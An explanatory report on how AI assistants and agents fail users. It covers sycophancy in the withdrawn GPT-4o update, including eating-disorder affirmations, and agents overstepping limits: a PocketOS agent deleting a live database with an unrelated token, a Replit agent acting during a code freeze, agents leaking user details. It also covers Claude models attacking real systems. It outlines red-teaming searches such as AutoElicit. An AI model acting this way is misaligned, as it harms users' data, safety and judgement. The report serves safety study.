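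Making people answer first gives them something to compare the advice with. Everyone in Bo's experiment did this, so the experiment can't show how much it helps. It does not solve the problem, because participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with advice, but would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. Zheng and colleagues note that forcing people to deliberate can reduce overreliance, but that people like it less. Answering first also helps little when people have no idea what the answer might be, such as when they ask what their headache means.

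### When asking questions backfires

The risk analysis for a health chatbot relied on the chatbot asking about symptoms before replying, which should reduce mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that asking questions first has a side effect. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the assistant's three replies broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

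People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. They also accepted more of the correct replies (76% versus 61%) and spent less time reading each reply (an average of 55 seconds versus 81). They felt better understood and more satisfied.

The assistant's questions seem to have made people less careful about the topics they covered. People accepted 60% of the faulty replies when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. A patient who has just answered a question about when a headache began might likewise assume that the assistant has handled that detail correctly.

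Assistants may still have good reason to ask questions. Even if asking questions raises acceptance of wrong replies from 39% to 52%, it reduces harm overall as long as it prevents more than a quarter of the wrong replies. Good medical questions could plausibly do that, but a developer would have to measure both effects to know.

### Better checking or better models

Researchers and safety organisations often want users to check AI answers more. ECRI tells users to do this, Kim and colleagues suggest directing users' attention to sources, and Zheng and colleagues want assistants designed to keep people scrutinising the answers.

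Others doubt that this is realistic, and the time that checking takes supports their view. In Kim's experiment, people who opened sources spent about one extra minute on a question. If an assistant is wrong one time in 20, a user who checks every answer spends about 20 minutes for each wrong one. Opening sources also increased the share of wrong answers caught by people by only 13 percentage points, so avoiding a single error would take more than two and a half hours. This estimate is rough, because people chose whether to click, and clicking also helped them to accept right answers. Still, few people would spend that long to avoid buying a bad pair of earbuds. Shaw and Nave point out that the best choice can be to defer to a system that usually does better than the user.

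Under the device makers' order of preference, fixing the model comes first. But a more reliable model still needs checks, because its users will be less prepared for the errors that remain. The most practical compromise is to make the model as reliable as possible and build checks into the few tasks where an error could do serious harm. For example, before giving a dose for a child, an assistant could ask the parent to read out the limit on the bottle.

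### Designing a test of reliance

A formative test of reliance needs planted errors, because if errors only occur naturally, the tester may not know which answers are wrong and participants may not encounter any. It also needs correct answers to measure underreliance. Zheng and colleagues offer a good model. They wrote each faulty paragraph to match a correct one in structure and length, so that only the error differed, and never told participants to look for errors.

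The errors in the AI's advice should come from the critical tasks in the risk analysis, and a pilot should measure how hard they are to spot. In Zheng's pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a factual error. If almost nobody can find an error, the test won't show which of two designs is better, but it does show that the developer can't rely on users to catch that kind of mistake.

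Testers should measure what people do with the answer, not just whether they doubt it, because people sometimes use answers they doubt. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted misinformation in a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan, then checked how much of it ended up in people's finished work. Some of its 77 participants hesitated over the misinformation and used it anyway. Similarly, Zheng's participants accepted the faulty paragraph in 90% of the cases where they recalled only suspecting a problem.

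To find out which errors the assistant caused, testers need participants' answers from before they saw its advice, or a comparison group without AI. They should also let participants answer "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice makes people less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy.

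Participants should have something to lose if they make a mistake. Bo's participants earned an average bonus of seven cents, which is probably too little to make people read as carefully as they would before spending their own money. For a shopping assistant, testers could let people keep the product they choose. Testers must correct every planted error before participants leave, whatever the subject.

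Participants should also use the assistant several times before it makes a serious mistake, ideally over days or weeks, because a single session can't show the effect of a good record. They should get feedback only if real users would. Fifteen people are enough to reveal a common form of overreliance, but far too few to show that a redesign has cut acceptance from 52% to 39%. Zheng and colleagues needed 180 people with two planted errors each to detect a difference of that size.

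Satisfaction surveys miss overreliance because people who accept a wrong answer usually don't know it's wrong. In Zheng's experiment, satisfaction rose along with the acceptance of errors. Kim's participants rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta justified its answers. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, its right answers scored 5.52 and its wrong answers 5.51.

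## Harmful replies nobody asked for, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the reliance experiments, researchers planted the bad answers, but assistants also produce harmful output unprompted. Researchers began measuring this before most people had used a chatbot, starting with offensive language, the easiest harm to count.

### Toxic endings to harmless sentences

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took about 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each one in half, and had five language models each write 25 endings for it, of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A commercial detector called Perspective API then estimated the probability that each ending was toxic, meaning a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted any ending that scored at least 0.5 as toxic.

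About 77,000 of the openings were harmless by the same measure. GPT-3, the largest of the models, still wrote at least one toxic ending for 50% of them, and the other models did so for 44% to 60%.

These figures look worse than everyday use would have been. Over 25 attempts, a small risk adds up. If every opening were equally risky, a 2.7% chance per attempt would be enough to give a 50% chance of at least one toxic ending. (The real average must be somewhat higher, because some openings are far riskier than others.)

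The openings were also unrepresentative. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so Gehman and colleagues deliberately collected extra ones. Half of the full sentences scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but only about 22,000 of the openings did. More than a third of the openings classed as harmless therefore came from sentences that turned toxic in the second half, and a model trained to predict web text will sometimes predict the toxic ending. Some of the harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

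The researchers also tried several remedies on GPT-2. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs only reduced the share of harmless openings with a toxic ending from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. This fits the device makers' preference for changing the design over adding a guard, though 23% would still be far too high for a product.

Image generators have a similar problem. In a public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler, volunteers submitted innocent-looking prompts that produced unsafe pictures. The volunteers were red teaming, deliberately trying to get past the filters, but an ordinary user could type the same words by chance.

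### What has changed since 2020

The models in the 2020 test only continued text. Developers also train modern assistants to follow instructions, which seems to make their output much less toxic. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested two small open models with and without this training. On harmless prompts, the toxicity figure fell from 20.3% without the training to 2.6% with it for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.7% to 4.7% for Mistral 7B.

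The 50% figure from 2020 and the later 3% figure are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues counted openings with at least one toxic ending in 25, while Zhang and colleagues describe their figure as an average score across outputs. But the comparison between trained and untrained versions of the same model is sound, because both received the same prompts. The improvement was much smaller when the prompts themselves were toxic, and the figures for the trained versions were 63% and 79%.

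*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the original 2020 prompts. The vast majority are unlikely to draw a toxic reply from current models, but a few still do.

A low rate of harmful replies can still mean many of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined real ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 2026. Per 100,000 replies, they found 39 with hateful content and 63 with harassment, or about one in 1,000 in total if no reply counted as both. Some users had presumably asked for such material, so the rate for those who had not must be lower, but the paper does not report that rate.

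*TriEval* (2026) criticises RealToxicityPrompts for measuring only toxicity and for relying on an outside scoring service that can change between versions. The narrow focus is the more serious problem for ordinary users, because a toxicity detector would have given the dangerous headache reply a very low toxicity score.

### Grok and South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reported that users had asked about a streaming service, video games and baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that when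 a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then brought up the same subject.

Grok's maker, xAI, said an employee had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and prevent employees from changing them without review.

Golbeck said it hardly mattered what people asked, so a test in which ordinary users asked a few everyday questions would probably have exposed the problem. But the employee bypassed xAI's review process, and a test within that process would not have run. Such a test protects users only if nobody can release even a few lines of changes without running it.

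### How user feedback entered GPT-4o's training

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went through a review, but OpenAI still had to withdraw it within days. The problem was sycophancy, the researchers' term for agreeing with users too much or flattering them. OpenAI explained what had happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

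In the final stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, and several signals score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data.

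Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

An example with invented scores shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid reply higher, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are higher for the flattering one.

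| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The candid reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as thumbs ratings count for less than a third of the total. Three changes that each gave user approval an extra 15% of the weight would each pass a separate test. Together they would give it 45%, and training would start to favour flattery. OpenAI's real signals are more complicated, but this is why testing the parts of an update separately reveals little about the effect of the whole update.

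### The checks before release

OpenAI did test the combined model. Its account describes four kinds of check that updates go through.

| Check | What it covers | What it found in this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Results "generally looked good" |
| Hands-on tests by experts | Whether the model's behaviour feels right in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
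| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Live comparison with a small number of users | Thumbs, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

Only the experts gave any warning. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good results from its evaluations and from users, and decided to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

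The live comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether the replies were good for people. A larger comparison would only have measured people's approval more precisely.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. In a use-related risk analysis, the row for sycophancy would have listed no test of the control, so a reviewer could have noticed the gap without foreseeing any particular conversation.

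### How users found the flattery

The update rolled out on April 24 and 25, and users soon complained about its flattery. The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives a more serious example, credited to Bloomberg. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

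That person was testing the chatbot, but someone who was ill could have sent the same message, and the reply would have put them in much more danger. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

On Sunday night, prompted by users' feedback and its own monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of the update exposed a very large number of people to it.

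The quick discovery is only partly reassuring, because the users who complained were those who had noticed that the praise was absurd. Users who believed the praise had no reason to complain, and they were the most likely to act on it. A milder version of the update would have drawn fewer complaints and could have stayed in use much longer.

### What OpenAI changed in its release process

In its May 2 post, OpenAI said it would:

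- treat problems with behaviour, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when live comparisons look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations

The commitment to block a release on qualitative evidence is probably the most important, because it reverses the decision that let this update through. It also brings OpenAI's practice closer to that of device makers, who have to explain a serious failure they observed in one participant even if the other 14 did well.

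It is harder to tell how fully OpenAI has followed through. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's researchers tracked across several models. The list includes emotional reliance but not sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy separately, but it would be an obvious thing to count in real conversations after what happened in 2025.

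Even emotional reliance, the closest category on the list, was hard to predict. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had the model answer messages from earlier conversations and used its answers to forecast a rate of 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 32.1.

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. If OpenAI had begun by studying its users, as device makers do, personal advice would have been an obvious thing to test.

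### How flattery affects people's judgement

The best evidence that flattery does harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

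In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The withdrawn update was therefore an extreme case of a common behavior, and restoring the older version of GPT-4o did not eliminate that behavior from ChatGPT.

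Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the flattered group's ratings differed from the other group's on scales from 1 to 7.

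| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

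Despite this, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering assistant more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". These participants preferred the replies that were worse for their judgement, whereas people in the reliance experiments often failed to notice wrong answers.

Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect people. Making the tone neutral instead of warm didn't reduce the effect on their judgement either.

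The main weakness of these experiments is that no group received a neutral reply. The researchers compared only supportive and critical replies, so they cannot say how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. They left out neutral replies partly because people often read them as agreement.

It is also unclear whether less willingness to apologise was always a bad result. In the imagined conflicts, the crowd had decided the participant was at fault, but nobody had judged the real ones. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also recorded participants' intentions shortly after the conversation, not what they did the following week.

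### Would formative testing have caught it?

Formative testing would have had a good chance of exposing the flattery, but only if the testers had looked at more than whether people liked the model.

The behaviour was common enough to appear in a very small test. If a model sides with people in half of the conflicts where they are wrong, and five participants each bring one such conflict, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will see it. OpenAI's experts sensed that something had changed without being asked to look for it. A formative test could have followed up by giving them personal problems to discuss with the model and asking what exactly felt off.

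An observer might not recognise a harmful reply as a failure. Pressing the wrong button on an infusion pump is a visible error, but when someone asks whether to quit their job and the assistant calls the idea brave, the conversation looks like a success. The participant smiles, rates the reply highly and says in the interview that nothing was confusing. In each of Cheng's experiments, the flattering assistant would have scored higher on an ordinary satisfaction survey.

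Testers therefore need something to compare the participant's decision with. They could ask each participant to discuss with the assistant a plan they know is seriously flawed, such as a business whose costs exceed its income even in the best month. Before and after the conversation, participants would say whether they would go ahead and how sure they were. If people became more confident in a plan that could not work, the test would have found a harm, even if they had enjoyed the conversation.

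When people ask for advice on their own decisions, no one knows the right answer, but testers can check what the reply left out. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. A reviewer can count these omissions without deciding who was right. Testers could also ask participants for the best argument against their plan, which someone who received good advice should be able to give.

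Confirming that a new model is worse than the old one would take more people. If flattery reduced the share who apologise from 75% to 50%, a test with about 60 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the smaller effect on willingness to repair in the live chats would take about 240 per group. The difference between two versions of GPT-4o would probably be smaller still, because both flattered people to some extent. OpenAI could afford even a test with several thousand participants, though not before every minor change.

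A single session would also miss harms that build up slowly, such as delusions that a chatbot reinforces over weeks of conversation.

### Satisfaction is not a safety measure

Developers have good reason to measure satisfaction because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much less informative, since people also give one when advice is merely pleasant. It would make sense to investigate replies that users dislike without treating approval as evidence that a reply is safe.

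Asking users later how satisfied they are is better than asking them at once, but it can still miss harm they never notice. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when bad advice does obvious harm. Someone who invests their savings in a hopeless business will probably be less pleased with the chatbot a year later. But someone who never apologised to a friend may still believe they were right and give the chatbot the same high score as before.

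Some people would object that adults are entitled to encouragement, and that a developer has no business deciding whether they should apologise or quit their jobs. This concern is reasonable, because a developer that judged every decision by its own idea of a good life would be intrusive. It applies much less to the clearest dangers, since hardly anyone wants an assistant to praise them for starving themselves. In other cases, the assistant can mention the strongest objection to the user's plan and still leave the decision to them.

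A test for flattery also needs cases where the user is right. Otherwise a model that criticised everyone would get a perfect score, even though it could cause harm, for example by telling someone who has left an abusive partner to go back and apologise. The Reddit forum has many posts in which the community decided the writer was not at fault, so a developer could use its posts to measure both flattery and unfair criticism.

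## Agents that do damage while following harmless instructions

Someone flattered by a chatbot can still reconsider before quitting a job, but an agent's user may never get that chance because the agent can finish before anyone reads what it did. In 2025 and 2026, several people lost data this way after giving an agent a routine task.

### How a cleanup deleted a course platform

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, published the most detailed account of such a loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata. On the evening of February 26, 2026, he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud service using Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs programs. He describes the evening step by step and takes the blame himself.

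Grigorev managed his cloud services with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them according to a written description. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the setup that already ran the course platform, but he added it to that setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev's Terraform state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new items, realised something was wrong and stopped the process, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to identify the duplicates so that it would delete only those.

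While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one. It then said it would stop deleting items one by one and use Terraform's "destroy" command, which would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. But the old state file included the course platform, so the command deleted the platform, a database with two and a half years of students' work, and every automatic backup he could see.

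Amazon's support staff found a copy that was invisible to him and restored it 24 hours later. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

The destroy command was dangerous because of the old state file, which Grigorev had supplied to make the cleanup safer. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only produced duplicates. If the new state file had stayed in place, the command would presumably have removed the duplicates and left the platform alone.

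Several things could have stopped the deletion. The agent could run commands and change files without asking, and it had access to the live platform as well as the new site. Terraform can list what it is about to destroy and wait for confirmation, but the agent ran it with automatic approval. Amazon also offers a setting that protects a database from deletion, but Grigorev turned it on only afterwards. Seeing the list might have been enough, since he had stopped the agent earlier that evening as soon as he saw one.

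### What the instruction left out

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. Grigorev was clear about the object, since he wanted only the duplicates removed. But he seems to have assumed that the agent would read the old folder without using it. A colleague who understood the purpose of the comparison would probably not have needed to be told this.

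He would have had to foresee this mix-up to rule it out with a more precise instruction, and there were many others he could equally have ruled out. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant rule and expectation, which would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language.

An incident in April 2026 shows how much an ordinary request leaves unsaid. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent ran into a mismatch in login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.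 It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. According to Crane, the agent understood the task but chose its own way around an obstacle, and nobody had mentioned deleting anything. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour even when the reason is false.

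Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could delete data. He also says Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose. A device maker would call this a use error that the interface made more likely.

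Railway later recovered the data, but by then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had spent a Saturday morning handing out cars without records of who had booked them.

People who do not program can lose files in the same way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude in November 2026 to renumber pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered through Dropbox.

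In other cases, the user stated the limit and the agent crossed it anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to copy some files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports that the copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. This account comes from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

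The agent lacked a fact about the folders that that developer may not have thought of either, so a clearer instruction would not have helped.

### Does naming the target help?

Ji and colleagues measured how much clearer wording helps. They wrote 69 routine jobs involved in running software, such as deleting an old branch of a program or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, a known flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. They then varied how plainly each instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared, live system. That gave 32 versions of each job, or 2,208 instructions. A program compared the system before and after each run to identify what the agent had changed.

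The paper tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets a model run commands. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object or went further than necessary. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but agents often did nothing, so the actual share of all runs was 27% to 46%.

How clearly the instruction identified the object made the largest difference. Agents that acted hit a wrong target in 9.6% of runs when the instruction identified the object uniquely, and in 75.1% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several objects. Vagueness about the action mattered less, because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out the rest.

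Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach a live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). This is worrying for anyone who hopes that an agent will slow down where a human would. It suggests that developers must decide for themselves which actions count as critical tasks and build in the caution.

These percentages do not describe everyday work, because the researchers deliberately made three-quarters of the instructions vague about the object and turned off all requests for approval. They also used small models that newer ones have since overtaken. The comparison between precise and vague wording is more reliable, since only the wording of each job changed.

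### Searching for innocent requests that go wrong

Ji and colleagues began with accidents that had already happened or that people already knew could happen. To find new ones, Jones, Zhang and colleagues built AutoElicit, a program that searches for harmless requests that lead an agent to do harm. They applied it to computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard as a person would. The search works as follows:

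1. Take an ordinary task from OSWorld, a public set of tasks on a simulated desktop, and record what the agent normally does with it.
2. Ask a language model to propose a harm that could plausibly occur during the task, along with a small change to the wording that might make it more likely.
3. Have three other models score the idea. The harm must be realistic and serious, and the new wording must sound like a normal request, have a safe reading and not ask for the harm.
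4. Run the agent on the reworded request. One model summarises what it did, and another judges whether it did harm.
5. If it did no harm, use the summary to revise the wording, check again that it is innocent, and repeat, up to 10 times.

In one example, a user asks an agent to create an account with limited rights on a computer that people log into remotely, and to let that account log in with a password. The agent turns on password login for every account, which makes the whole machine easier to break into. The request is harmless, and a careful administrator would have changed the setting only for the new account.

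The first three steps produced 361 starting variants of 66 tasks and cost a few hundred dollars. To make sure that the new wording caused any harm, the researchers kept only tasks that had led to no harm in five runs with their original wording. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the search found harm for up to 72.5% of the 109 variants that used the operating system and up to 60.8% of the 194 that used several applications. About a tenth of the variants led to harm that the judging model rated high or critical.

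These are success rates for a search. They do not mean that an agent does harm in 72.5% of ordinary tasks. AutoElicit had up to ten tries at each variant and learned from every failure. Even with no learning, a 12% chance of harm on each try would add up to a 72% chance over ten tries:

1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one revision after the first wording. A person who asks once, in their own words, would trigger much less harm.

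The automatic judge also overreported harm. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the harms it had reported and confirmed 79.5%. If the same share applied to all the reported harms, the two headline figures would fall to about 58% and 48%. Only one of 50 runs that the judge had labeled harmless turned out to be harmful.

The search's most useful product may be a set of 117 rewordings that people confirmed were innocent but led to harm. The researchers gave each one to seven other agents, three times per agent. Between 35% and 54% of the rewordings, depending on the agent, led to harm at least once. The same requests led agents from different companies to do harm, which suggests a shared weakness. Many were vague requests to clean something up, which led agents to delete too much.

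In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 90.5% of these, the harm was wasted effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage. In about 12%, the developer's instruction left out something important and the agent misread their intent. The method misses any damage that the developer did not notice or mention, but the results suggest that serious losses are a small part of what goes wrong in everyday use.

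### Why plain mistakes should count

AutoElicit excludes harm caused by simple slips, such as when an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save". Jones and colleagues call this a general mistake, and they expect such mistakes to become rarer as models improve. They therefore count only cases in which the agent took deliberate steps towards a harmful result.

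That is a sensible way to choose a research problem but a poor way to decide whether an agent is ready for release. A usability engineer would count the mistaken click, because the user loses the file either way. A slip that will be rare in two years can still destroy someone's work today. Giving the user a way to recover the file also helps in both cases.

The two can be hard to tell apart. The researchers relied on the agent's written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not reflect what drove its actions. OpenAI's agent Operator shows no such reasoning, so they could judge it only by its actions. The case of the 48,218 deleted files is also hard to classify. The agent meant to clear a test folder and failed to recognise what the folders inside it were, which sounds like a plain mistake, and the loss was one of the largest described here.

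### Harm that starts with the agent and threats in its surroundings

Two hand-built sets of tasks test for similar problems. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which every instruction is harmless and the harm becomes apparent only once the agent is at work. *Just Do It!?* (2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks that test for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to keep pursuing a goal when the circumstances are reason to stop.

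When an agent does harm while following a harmless instruction, the harm can start with the agent or with something already in its environment. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder. If the agent deletes the only copy of a contract, the harm starts with the agent. It starts with the environment if a criminal has planted a document in the folder with instructions to send the folder's contents elsewhere, and the agent follows them. OS-BLIND covers both kinds of harm, while AutoElicit excludes anything an attacker has planted.

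The user is innocent in both cases, but developers need different methods to find each one. An attacker chooses the planted document and will change it when a defence works, so developers need red teamers to imagine the next version. Nobody is trying to make an agent delete the contract, so developers can look for that failure by watching people tidy their folders, and a fix is likely to last. With a single score for both, developers couldn't tell which kind of work the agent needs.

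Neither set can show how often harm happens. The BLIND-ACT researchers tried their tasks on several agents while writing them and dropped the tasks that did not reliably bring out the behaviour. Device testers do something similar, with good reason, when they set off a rare alarm for every participant. But the selection also makes comparisons between agents unfair. If a task stayed in the set because certain agents failed it, those agents will look worse than one that was not used in the selection.

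### Sharing more than the task needs

An agent can also do harm by telling a website too much about its user. *SPILLage* (2026) calls this oversharing and classifies it by whether the agent reveals the information in typed text or through its actions on the page, and by whether it does so openly or lets someone infer it. An agent looking for a flat might type "recently divorced" into a search box, or it might just tick the filters a newly single parent would choose. A check on typed text could catch only the first.

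*AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents for a less obvious kind of leak. In one scenario, the agent learned which subscription plan the user had, then visited another site that offered general help and a guide for each plan. Opening the guide for the user's plan would reveal the plan to that site.

In 1,383 sessions, the agent had written a note saying it would not share what it had learned, but it gave the information away in 784 of them (56.7%). One agent noted that it was keeping the plan private and then opened the guide for that plan. In the same scenario, a Gemini agent worked out that opening the guide would disclose the plan and chose general help instead.

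As with the 614 folders, the agents had the right rule but failed to recognize that it applied to the next step. A user watching the screen would probably miss the problem too, because opening a help page looks harmless. No one can take the information back, so a developer cannot rely on undo.

### When the instruction itself is false

Users also give agents wrong information. In a set of cases that Anthropic made public in 2026, the instructions came from professional testers who had made an honest mistake.

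To measure how well Claude models could break into computers, testers gave each model a fictional target and a hidden piece of text to retrieve. They told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test system, and the models could reach the real internet. On July 30, Anthropic reported that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed. In the most serious of the four, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

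At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now thinks the models explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued the exercise recklessly.

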